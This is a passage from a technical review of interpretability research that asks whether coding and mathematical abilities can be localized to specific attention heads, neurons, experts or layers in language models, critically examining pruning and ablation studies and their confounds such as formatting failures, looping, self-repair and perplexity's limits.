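They found no heads of this kind in the 8B model, and no real knowledge heads. Removing the five best candidates lowered the WMDP scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. They suggest that heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models, but their 8B result does little to support this.

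Heads that deal with the form of a task may transfer best between datasets. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The heads that recognise the task were largely the same across datasets, while the heads involved in learning it varied a great deal. In the Llama models, removing the top 3% of recognition heads, identified on film reviews, reduced accuracy to near zero on three of six other datasets. The effect was weaker in Qwen. None of these datasets involved code, but the result means that transfer alone can't prove a search has found a skill.

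### What does a 96% overlap measure?

*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models store general capabilities in identifiable neurons but have no fixed place for single facts. Its main result is a neuron overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K.

To score a feed-forward neuron, they raise its activation in steps from zero to its normal value and add up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the neurons whose scores lie far from the mean, which in Llama 2 7B are about 0.14% of the total. They then split 1,600 GSM8K problems in two and located neurons separately with each half. If the halves give the sets $a$ and $b$, the overlap is

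$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|a\cap b|}{|a|} + \frac{|a\cap b|}{|b|}\right).$$

The 96.42% is the agreement between two halves of one dataset, GSM8K. It shows that the scores are stable, unlike many rankings of heads and experts. But the two halves share a format and a style as well as a subject, and a neuron that matters for every kind of text would also appear in both, so the agreement doesn't show that the neurons are specific to math.

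Overlaps between datasets are more informative. The figures are percentages for Llama 2 7B.

| Neurons located on | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 40 | 42 | 15 |
| Emotion (sentiment) | 40 | 41 | 98 | 43 | 13 |
| Code25K (code) | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 90 |

The neurons found for code are clearly different from those found for the other datasets. The 92% overlap between the two mathematics datasets, MetaMath and GSM8K, is weaker evidence than it seems, because MetaMath was made by rewriting problems from GSM8K and one other dataset. Emotion and IMDb are a better test, since both involve judging the sentiment of a text but come from different sources. They share 43% of their neurons, hardly more than the 40% that Emotion shares with GSM8K. If the method had found neurons for judging sentiment, the overlap between Emotion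 and IMDb should be much higher. The same test can't be done for code, because Code25K is the only code dataset.

Huang and colleagues removed the located neurons in some experiments and tuned them in others. Setting the Code25K neurons to zero lowered the Code25K score by 8.0 points in Llama 2 7B and by 27.9 in the 13B version, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.1 in each. The located neurons therefore matter for code, but they are not specific to it. Removing them also eliminated nearly all of the Emotion score in both models, and lowered it more than removing the neurons located on Emotion itself. The removal test was uninformative for mathematics because the intact models scored only 0.00% and 0.38% on GSM8K.

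In the tuning experiments, Huang and colleagues trained only the located neurons on one dataset and tested the model on the others. Training the GSM8K neurons raised the model's score by 25 points on GSM8K and 22 on MetaMath, which they take as evidence of a mathematical capability that spans datasets. But training the Emotion neurons on Emotion, which contains no mathematics, also raised the GSM8K score by 24 points.

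Format may again explain the results, since tuning may simply have taught the models to give a valid answer, after which they guessed. Huang and colleagues describe their GSM8K task as needing some skill at multiple choice, and nearly every tuned model scores close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. In one setting, even training random neurons brought the score to 24%.

### Choosing experts with different text

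The experts selected using one mathematics competition are mostly the same as those selected using another. Dong and colleagues ranked the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 on four sets of competition problems and kept the top 128 for each set. Any two of the resulting selections of experts shared more than 84%, whereas two random selections of 128 would share 50% on average. Five coding problems with the model's answers were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128 experts for code, and 25 were enough to identify 99%.

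Dong and colleagues tested a model pruned for one kind of problem on several other kinds, including tasks in which the model operates a computer by typing commands, which is close to programming. They did not compare two ordinary coding benchmarks.

| Experts kept | LiveCodeBench (%) | Operating a computer (%) | AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 256 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
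| 128 for coding | 61.1 | 16.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 |
| 128 for mathematics | 46.1 | 3.5 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| 128 for science | 53.6 | 4.2 | 64.6 | 70.1 |

A model that keeps only its coding experts is far better at operating a computer than one that keeps only its mathematics or science experts, so coding and computer use have something in common. It still loses three fifths of the intact model's score. With 128 experts chosen for the computer tasks instead, the model scores 37.9%, so the loss comes from keeping the wrong experts rather than too few.

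The science row is surprising because experts chosen on science questions preserve 85% of the coding score, while experts chosen on coding problems preserve only 56% of the science score. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning removes specialists but spares a core of experts for reasoning. That would explain why the science experts preserve most of the coding score, but not why the coding experts do poorly on science.

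The kind of text used to choose experts matters even within one subject. When Dong and colleagues chose which experts to keep using only the model's answers to coding problems, DeepSeek-V3-0324, a sibling of R1, scored 47.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.0% when they used only the questions. R1's score fell less, from 59.3% to 50.9%. Coding questions are mostly English prose, so they activate experts for reading about a program more than experts for writing one. Both models scored zero when the experts were chosen using general web pages.

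Two studies of general-purpose pruning found that the choice of calibration text mattered less. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A varied sample resembling the model's training data worked at least as well as text like the test questions, and English text alone preserved performance in seven languages. These results need not conflict with the zero scores in Dong and colleagues' experiment, because a varied sample would include some code, while web pages include very little.

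*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) kept only eight experts per layer. Changing the subject of the text used to choose them replaced 22 to 30% of those experts, but final accuracy on general benchmarks changed by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Many experts must be interchangeable for such benchmarks, at least when retraining follows the pruning. Neither study's results bear directly on code.

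### Is coding easier to locate in larger models?

In the first selective pruning experiments, the larger OPT and Galactica models had higher separability scores than the smaller ones, both for code against general text and for Python against code in general. Superposition may explain this, since a model with fewer neurons has to fit more features into each one.

The measure may exaggerate the difference, though. In the smallest models, with 125 million parameters, top-ten accuracy stopped falling at about 30%, perhaps because even a badly damaged model can predict very common tokens. This floor would keep the separability score low even if the abilities relied on separate neurons.

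Bair and colleagues' results for code don't support their stronger claim that removing five heads does substantially more damage in larger models.

| Model | Heads in total | MBPP before (%) | MBPP after (%) | Fall (points) | Share of MBPP lost | Share of GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 6.9 | 21% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 10.4 | 23% | 62% |
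| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 11.7 | 20% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 53.6 | 4.6 | 49.0 | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 37.6 | 2.7 | 34.9 | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 100% | 51% |

In Llama, the fall in points grows with model size, but only because larger models start with higher scores. Each model loses about a fifth of its score. In Qwen, the smallest model has the largest fall in points, and all three lose so much that a trend would be hard to see. For mathematics, the share of the score lost shrinks with model size in Llama and follows no pattern in Qwen.

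The claim survives if concentration is measured by the fraction of heads that accounts for a given share of the score. Five heads account for the same share in both Llama models, but they are 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.5% in the 8B model, so coding is about twice as concentrated at 8B. By this measure, Qwen-2.5-14B would be the most concentrated of all, since removing 0.25% of its heads eliminates the whole score.

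However, the Qwen figures are hard to trust for comparing model sizes. The intact 14B model does worse than the 3B model on MBPP and GSM8K, although it does better on all four general benchmarks. Like the 7B model, it may lose many points for the form of its answers.

### Differences between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Model family matters far more than model size in these results. Removing five heads lowers MBPP scores by 20 to 23% in Llama models and by 91 to 100% in Qwen models. But GSM8K scores fall by similar percentages in both families, so Qwen doesn't simply concentrate all its abilities in fewer heads than Llama does.

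Some of Qwen's coding heads may be general ones. Two of the five listed for Qwen-2.5-3B are in the first layer, where Bair and colleagues found the universal heads of the two larger Qwen models. A universal head can easily be mistaken for a coding head. Removing the one in Qwen-2.5-14B lowers the average of two coding benchmarks by 44.5 points and mathematics by 19.7, but the general benchmarks by only 1.9.

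The other languages affected by removing one programming language's neurons also differ between models. Yin and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model trained for code. As in Llama-3.1-8B, removing a language's own neurons lowered its score more than removing random ones did. The loss for Go was 94%, close to Llama's 88%, and removing the C++ neurons again lowered the Java score much more than random removal did.

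Python and JavaScript are the exception. Removing the Python neurons lowered Llama's JavaScript score by 77.6% but Qwen's by only 1.2%, or two problems out of 161. Removing the same number of random neurons made Qwen solve 26 fewer JavaScript problems. The Python result is also weaker in Qwen, which solved 72 Python problems without the Python neurons and 90 without the random ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

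Yin and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture or training data. Size could also explain it, since Qwen has four times as many parameters. Qwen also starts at 98% on JavaScript, compared with 71 to 79% in the other languages, so it may be able to lose some ability there before its score drops.

In the code-trained Qwen, removing one language's neurons never reduced performance on another language by more than 24%. This fits poorly with the suggestion by Kargaran and colleagues that heavy training on code makes programming languages share neurons.

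Jha repeated the Qwen keep-half experiment on the experts in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 30 layers of 128 experts, using the same text to score them. The table shows HumanEval+ scores, with the random figures averaged over three draws.

| Half of the experts kept by | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (%) | Gemma-4-26B-A4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (all experts kept) | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Routing mass | 87.2 | 89.0 |
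| REAP | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Mean norm | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Contrastive score | 20.1 | 64.0 |
| Random choice | 26.8 | 14.2 |

The main result holds in both model families. Half of the experts can do nearly all the coding if they are chosen well, but not if they are chosen at random. The two families differ in which selection method works better. With half the experts kept, routing mass beats REAP on Gemma by 12.8 points, with a 95% range of 6.7 to 18.9. On Qwen, REAP leads by 2.4 points, which could be chance, and its lead becomes decisive only when a quarter of the experts remain. Gemma solves no problems with a quarter of its experts chosen by REAP. Lasby and colleagues reported that REAP did consistently better than other methods on models from 20 billion to a trillion parameters, so Gemma is an exception.

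The contrastive score's performance changes even more between models. It did worse than random choice on Qwen, but on Gemma it beat mean norm on HumanEval+ and narrowly beat REAP on MBPP+, by 53.4% to 51.1%. Jha still says that the contrastive score's failure to match scores based on the size of an expert's output replicates, but these figures don't support that claim.

Jha offers no mechanism for the reversals. Gemma may depend less on its experts for general functions. Every token in Gemma also passes through an ordinary feed-forward block beside the experts, and that block could supply much of the syntax and formatting that the contrastive score excludes. Qwen has an expert that is always on, but it may supply less of the syntax and formatting. If so, the finding that coding needs general experts as well as distinctive ones would still apply to Gemma, except that the general part would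 be outside the pool of experts.

### How large are the models tested?

Experiments on experts have used much larger models than experiments on heads or on the neurons for a programming language. Bair and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Dong and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and V3, which each have 671 billion. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and both models lost at most 2% on code generation.

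Computing requirements explain much of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it needs dozens of data-centre processors. Scoring its experts takes only one run over a few solved problems, whereas searching for heads requires the model to write thousands of programs. Jha's software needs the whole model in memory to score its experts, so it can't score the largest open models on a single machine.

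The results from the very large models don't show whether size makes abilities easier to locate. Dong and colleagues note that earlier research found that experts in Mixtral, which has eight per layer, specialised more by syntax than by subject. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 smaller experts per layer, and this finer division could produce more specialised experts whatever the model's size.

Training makes some difference even when size and architecture stay the same. R1 has extra training in reasoning that V3 lacks. Both keep 96% of their LiveCodeBench score with half their experts, but with a quarter of them, R1 keeps 67% and V3 58%. On the average of all eight benchmarks, however, V3 holds up much better than R1.

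None of these experiments tested the strongest current systems. Their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't prune them. The developers also don't publish the models' sizes, so we don't know how much they differ in parameter count from the models tested. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2 date from 2025, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since then.

Before pruning, R1 solved 63% of a set of self-contained competition problems, while current systems work for hours on whole software projects, running commands and fixing their own mistakes. The parts a model needs to write a short function may not be enough for such projects. When Dong and colleagues kept only R1's coding experts, the model retained 96% of its original score on competition problems but only 39% of its original score on operating a computer.

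## Does a lower score after pruning mean the ability was located?

A lower score shows that a pruned model does a task worse, but not why. Setting a unit to zero can disrupt other parts of the model, one wrong bracket can make an otherwise correct program fail, and other units can hide a loss by making up for it. Comparing the result with random removal rules out only the damage that any removal of that size would do. Researchers have ruled out most of the other explanations for arithmetic in Llama, but few of them for code.

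### Damage from the ablation itself

A unit's output on a text $x$ is the sum of its average over some reference text, $\mu$, and a deviation from that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both the mean $\mu$ and the deviation from it. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, so it removes only the deviation, which varies from text to text. If a neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, zeroing it changes the activation by an average squared amount of 25.04, while replacing it with its mean changes it by 0.04. Nearly all of the change from zeroing comes from removing a constant, which later layers may depend on even if it carries no information about the text.

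*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) therefore recommends replacement values that keep the model close to its usual activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two kinds of ablation when cutting a model down to the parts that one task needs. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more parts to perform well. Bair and colleagues zeroed most of a model's heads in their keep-only trials, which may partly explain why they found that the coding heads were not sufficient.

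Mean ablation has its own difficulty, because the result depends on which text is used to compute the average. Suppose a head's output is always near 5 on code and near 0 on prose. Replacing it with its average on code changes almost nothing when the model writes a program, so the head looks unimportant. Replacing it with its average on prose removes a signal that the text is code, and the program may fail. The average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0.1 on nine tokens out of ten and 5 on the tenth has a mean of 0.59. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tries two alternatives to the mean, the neuron's most common value and its value on some other input.

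*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop in score only as evidence that the model depends on the head "under complete removal". The results for the coding heads in Llama and Qwen don't yet justify a stronger conclusion, because Bair and colleagues tried mean ablation only on the mathematics heads.

Removing units can also hurt performance on a task whose main mechanism is elsewhere. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small and tested it on two tasks whose mechanisms in the model earlier researchers had traced. In the name task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A group of 26 attention heads handles this, and some of them copy the right name to the output. In the year task, which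 Haider and colleagues used, the model has to complete a span such as "1743 to 17" with a later year. This task depends mostly on feed-forward blocks. The table shows accuracy after 30% of the neurons or heads were removed.

| Removed | Name task (%) | Year task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| neurons, chosen by size of weights | 17.7 | 0.2 |
| neurons, chosen at random | 35.6 | 33.8 |
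| heads, chosen by size of weights | 51.4 | 66.1 |
| heads, chosen at random | 36.4 | 49.9 |

Under both selection methods, removing neurons did more damage than removing heads on both tasks, though the difference was tiny for random selection on the name task. An experimenter who relied on the larger drop would place both abilities in the neurons, which is roughly right for the year task but wrong for the name task. The comparison is slightly uneven, because removing 30% of the neurons removes about twice as many weights as removing 30% of the heads.

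The 17.7% accuracy is well below the 50% that a model would get by guessing between the two names. All 26 heads were still there, but the heads that copy names now attended to the wrong name. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right name. These heads could still copy, but their input was bad. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed more neurons, accuracy rose to 33.7% with half of them removed and 42.2% with 70% removed, as the misleading signal weakened along with everything else.

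The paper attributes the heads' errors to the removal of the neurons with the largest weights, which had supplied the information needed to distinguish the names. But it describes its pruning method as removing the neurons with the smallest weights, so this explanation is doubtful. The experiment also only set the removed neurons to zero. Repeating it with each neuron set to its average value would show whether the heads went wrong because they lost information or because they received unfamiliar input.

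A coding benchmark would not reveal this kind of failure, because a program that applies the right method to the wrong variable fails its tests, and so does a program from a model that can no longer code at all.

### Broken syntax and endless loops

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers, which differed from model to model, sharply lowered scores on HumanEval+ and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, while summarisation performance was mostly maintained. From the scores alone, such a layer would look like a site of coding or mathematical skill.

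The failed programs suggest a narrower loss than the ability to write code. Without layer 23, Qwen-2.5-7B made far more errors in matching brackets. Removing some layers of Mistral-7B led to malformed markers around the code, which can prevent the testing software from reading the program. In one example, a pruned model had to find the smallest number of changes that would make a list read the same in both directions. It correctly compared each element with its mirror image and counted the mismatches, but it wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`. The program works if the last bracket is corrected, but gets no credit as written.

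Matching brackets is part of writing code, so a unit that does this is in one sense a coding unit, but the model doesn't work out the solution there. Undefined variables, another error that Shrestha and colleagues counted, are harder to classify, because the model may have misspelled a name or lost track of what its own program had computed.

Training does not remove these errors. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the models on answers written by the intact versions. The models still left brackets unbalanced and variables undefined, especially on MBPP+, which lacks the opening line that HumanEval+ supplies. On HumanEval+, more of Qwen's programs were syntactically valid, but far fewer were correct. Lost syntax therefore explains only part of the fall in score in such models.

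Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from the ability to write out a solution. They gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still dropped when they removed layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic as well as its ability to write out a solution. Bair and colleagues tested the removal of coding heads only by having models write programs. A test like the arithmetic one could ask a pruned model which of two short programs is correct, or what a program will print.

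A model's score can also fall because it repeats itself. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) ranked the feed-forward neurons of models specialised for code or mathematics by how much more active they were on that subject than on reading comprehension and everyday dialogue. Removing the top 10% brought scores on the subject to nearly zero and produced incoherent, looping text, while answers to the other two kinds of prompt stayed fairly close to those of the intact model. Pruning could produce this result by removing the ability to code, but also by making the model loop whenever it had to write code, however much knowledge of programming it retained.

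Siam and colleagues also removed the 35% of neurons least specific to code from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Its HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 6.7%, and in a check of its output, 92% of its answers looped or failed to stop. After they fine-tuned the pruned model on 7,000 code examples, only 1.5% did so, and the score rose to 31.1%. The looping probably caused some of the drop in score, although the model may also have learned something from the examples.

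Looping doesn't explain every drop in score either. Shrestha and colleagues found little repetition after removing the layers whose loss lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores most. Removing layer 24 from Mistral did produce rambling text, but only after a valid answer, so the score barely fell. Experimenters need to read or sort the failed programs to know which kind of failure they caused.

After each failed problem, Jha also showed the model a failing test with the expected result and let it try again. Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts gained 3.9 percentage points more from this than the full model did (95% range 1.1 to 6.6). A small part of its deficit therefore came from mistakes it could correct after seeing a failing test.

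### Why perplexity can improve while coding fails

Jha's measurements of Qwen3.6 show how little perplexity can reveal about a pruned model.

| Version of the model | Perplexity on code | HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 5.38 | 89.0 |
| a quarter of the experts, chosen by REAP | 5.45 | 78.7 |
| the same quarter after fine-tuning | 4.85 | 84.1 |
| a random half of the experts | 4.82 | 31.1 |

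The model with a random half of its experts has almost the same perplexity as the fine-tuned model, yet its HumanEval+ score is 53 points lower. Part of the reason is that the model never has to continue from its own errors in a perplexity test.

Averaging could also contribute. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine and five are decisive, such as the choice between `<` and `<=`. The second and third columns give the probabilities that two invented models assign to the right token.

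| Model | Routine tokens | Decisive tokens | Perplexity | Chance of sampling all five decisive tokens correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.94 | 59% |
| Pruned | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 0.03% |

The pruned model has better perplexity because it is slightly better at predicting the many tokens that hardly matter. An intact model can easily do worse on those tokens, for instance because it gives higher probability to variable names other than the ones in the text.

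Formatting can have an even larger effect. The intact Gemma model had a perplexity of 170.8 on code with the usual chat markers around the text and 12.2 without them, though the same model solves 92.7% of HumanEval+. Perplexity was also misleading in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's comparison. Removing 30% of GPT-2's neurons, chosen by weight size, left it with a perplexity of 74.6 on simple stories, while removing a random 30% of its heads left it with 140.1. The version with neurons removed did far worse on the name task despite its lower perplexity.

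Pochinkov and Schoots relied on next-token accuracy and perplexity in their code experiments. Their conclusion that pruning destroyed coding ability is safe for the heaviest pruning, because a model that has lost 80% of its accuracy on code tokens is very unlikely to write a working program. But a 5% drop in next-token accuracy on general text does not show that the model could still answer questions or carry through an argument, since Jha's model lost most of its coding ability with no rise in perplexity. The experiments are good evidence that some neurons help to predict code much more than prose, but weaker evidence that programming can be separated from other skills. The finding that feed-forward neurons are usually more selective than attention neurons also rests on next-token accuracy, and it might change if someone ran the model's programs instead.

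### Other units can take over

Self-repair makes a unit look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, using factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues first calculated how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much because ablation may also disrupt later layers.

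In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more once the earlier one was gone. Some feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading answer's score down, also pushed less. With invented numbers, the effect on the score looks like this:

| Source | Intact model | After ablating layer A |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +3 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | +1 | +2 |
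| Late feed-forward layers | −2 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | +1 |

Suppose layer A contributes 3 points to a model's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1 because other layers compensate, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it doesn't depend on training with parts of the model disabled. They replaced the ablated layer's activations with those from 15 other prompts and averaged the results, which varied considerably between replacements.

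Layers also adjust to one another when none has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's output tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they scaled the earlier layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. If one layer adds 10 units of something and the next subtracts 4, removing the first layer also removes the need for the correction, so the net loss is 6.

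In Llama-3.1-8B, these corrections were most frequent on line breaks, brackets, numbers and other tokens whose meaning depends on context, and least frequent on ordinary English words. Code has many such tokens, so ablation might understate a layer's contribution more on code than on prose. Patrawala and colleagues did not test this.

Llama keeps four fifths of its MBPP score without its five coding heads. These heads may contribute little to most programs, or other heads may compensate for their removal (self-repair). An experimenter could test this by removing the five heads, recording which later units change their output, and then removing those units as well. If the score fell much more than it does when only the later units are removed, that would point to self-repair. Until someone does this, the size of a drop is a poor estimate of how much a unit normally contributes, because zeroing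 tends to enlarge the drop and self-repair tends to shrink it.

### Abilities that return after brief training

Pruned models often regain much of what they lost after a little training.

| Model | Removed | Trained on | Test | Intact (%) | Pruned (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | three quarters of the experts | 1,863 answers, mostly on software | HumanEval+ | 89.0 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
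| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35% of neurons | 7,000 code examples | HumanEval | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | some of the layers | GSM8K training problems | GSM8K | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |

The first row comes from Jha, the second from Siam and colleagues, and the third from Shrestha and colleagues. In each case, the model regained between half and two thirds of the lost score.

Jha's result is the most informative about location because the remaining experts did not change. Training adjusted only the router, the attention layers and the expert that every token passes through, which together made up less than 1% of the pruned model's weights. It took under three hours. The model gained nine problems on HumanEval+ and ten on MBPP+, or 23% of what it had lost on MBPP+. Over both benchmarks, it newly solved 43 problems and newly failed 24, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.027).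 Only one of the 43 shared a long run of words with the training data.

Most of what the model needed to recover its programming ability must already have been in the parts that remained, because it could hardly have learned programming from 1,863 answers. This is further evidence that many of the deleted experts were replaceable.

Some pruned models stayed well below their original scores. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% on GSM8K after the same treatment as Llama, against 46.1% when intact. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. Even after further fine-tuning, it solved only 15.3% of MBPP+, about a third of the original model's score. Its developers reported better results after more stages of training, so such a model may be able to recover more.

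All three experiments in the table removed the units that seemed least important, so they don't show whether coding ability returns after a model loses the units most specific to it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that retraining can restore concepts that researchers have deliberately pruned. To test this for coding, an experimenter could remove the heads or neurons most specific to code and then fine-tune the model on prose that contains no code. If the model began to write working programs again, that would mean the removal had disrupted the ability without erasing it. If only code examples helped, the next step would be to check whether the model needed fewer of them than a similar model that had never seen code.

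### What "located" can mean

Researchers use "located" in at least three senses. A small part of a model may contain information that an outside program can read, it may drive the model's output, or it may be the best place to make a change. One part need not do all three. For example, a classifier might tell from a layer's activations whether a line of code is inside a loop, but the model might never use that information when it writes the next line. Even an untrained network preserves differences between tokens, so reading something from a layer is weak evidence that the model has learned to use it there.

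The best-known mismatch comes from research on editing facts. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the model's representation of a sentence's subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original internal state at one point at a time to see where this brings the answer back. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the strongest effects, and editing the weights of such a block could change the fact the model gave, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

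*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) then compared each layer's tracing score with how well edits to that layer worked. The score was almost useless for predicting the best layer to edit. A successful edit alone therefore doesn't confirm a location. It doesn't show whether edits work better where the tracing score is higher, whether the change had to be made at that place, or whether a change elsewhere would have worked as well.

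Pruning tests only which parts of a model affect its output. If removing five heads ruins a model's programs, that does not show that those heads contain readable information about programming, or that retraining them would be the best way to make the model forget how to code. No study of coding compares effect on output, readable information and usefulness for retraining in the same components. Llama's L24H31, the only head that all four searches for coding heads returned, would be a natural place to start. Researchers could check what a classifier can read from its output, how the model's programs fail without it, and whether changing its weights alters coding more than changing the weights of other heads.

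### Where ablation agrees with other evidence

The best evidence that ablation can show where a model does something comes from the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues looked only at how scores changed when heads were removed, and they found two of the three heads to which Nikankin and colleagues had assigned specific roles in arithmetic. A random draw of five of the model's 1,024 heads would include at least two of those three about once in 17,500 draws.

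The agreement is persuasive because some of the evidence was gathered without ablation. In the intact model, the two heads tend to attend to the numbers in a calculation, as we would expect if arithmetic depends on them.

Other results for these heads count against several of the rival explanations. Replacing the outputs of the five mathematics heads with zeros lowered accuracy on plain calculations by 60.2 points, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 55.4, so little of the drop comes from the use of zeros. The calculation test measures the probability the model assigns to given answers, so broken formatting or looping can't explain the drop. Scores on general benchmarks fell by only one point, so these heads probably don't handle the format of multiple-choice questions.

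The coding heads have passed fewer of these checks. The heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B using MBPP also matter for HumanEval, and removing five random heads does much less harm. But no one has mean-ablated the coding heads, tested them on a coding task that doesn't involve writing a program, or described what they attend to. Recording where L24H31 attends while the intact model writes a few hundred programs would take little work, and would show whether the head follows something specific to code, such as the definition of a variable, or something that any long answer needs.
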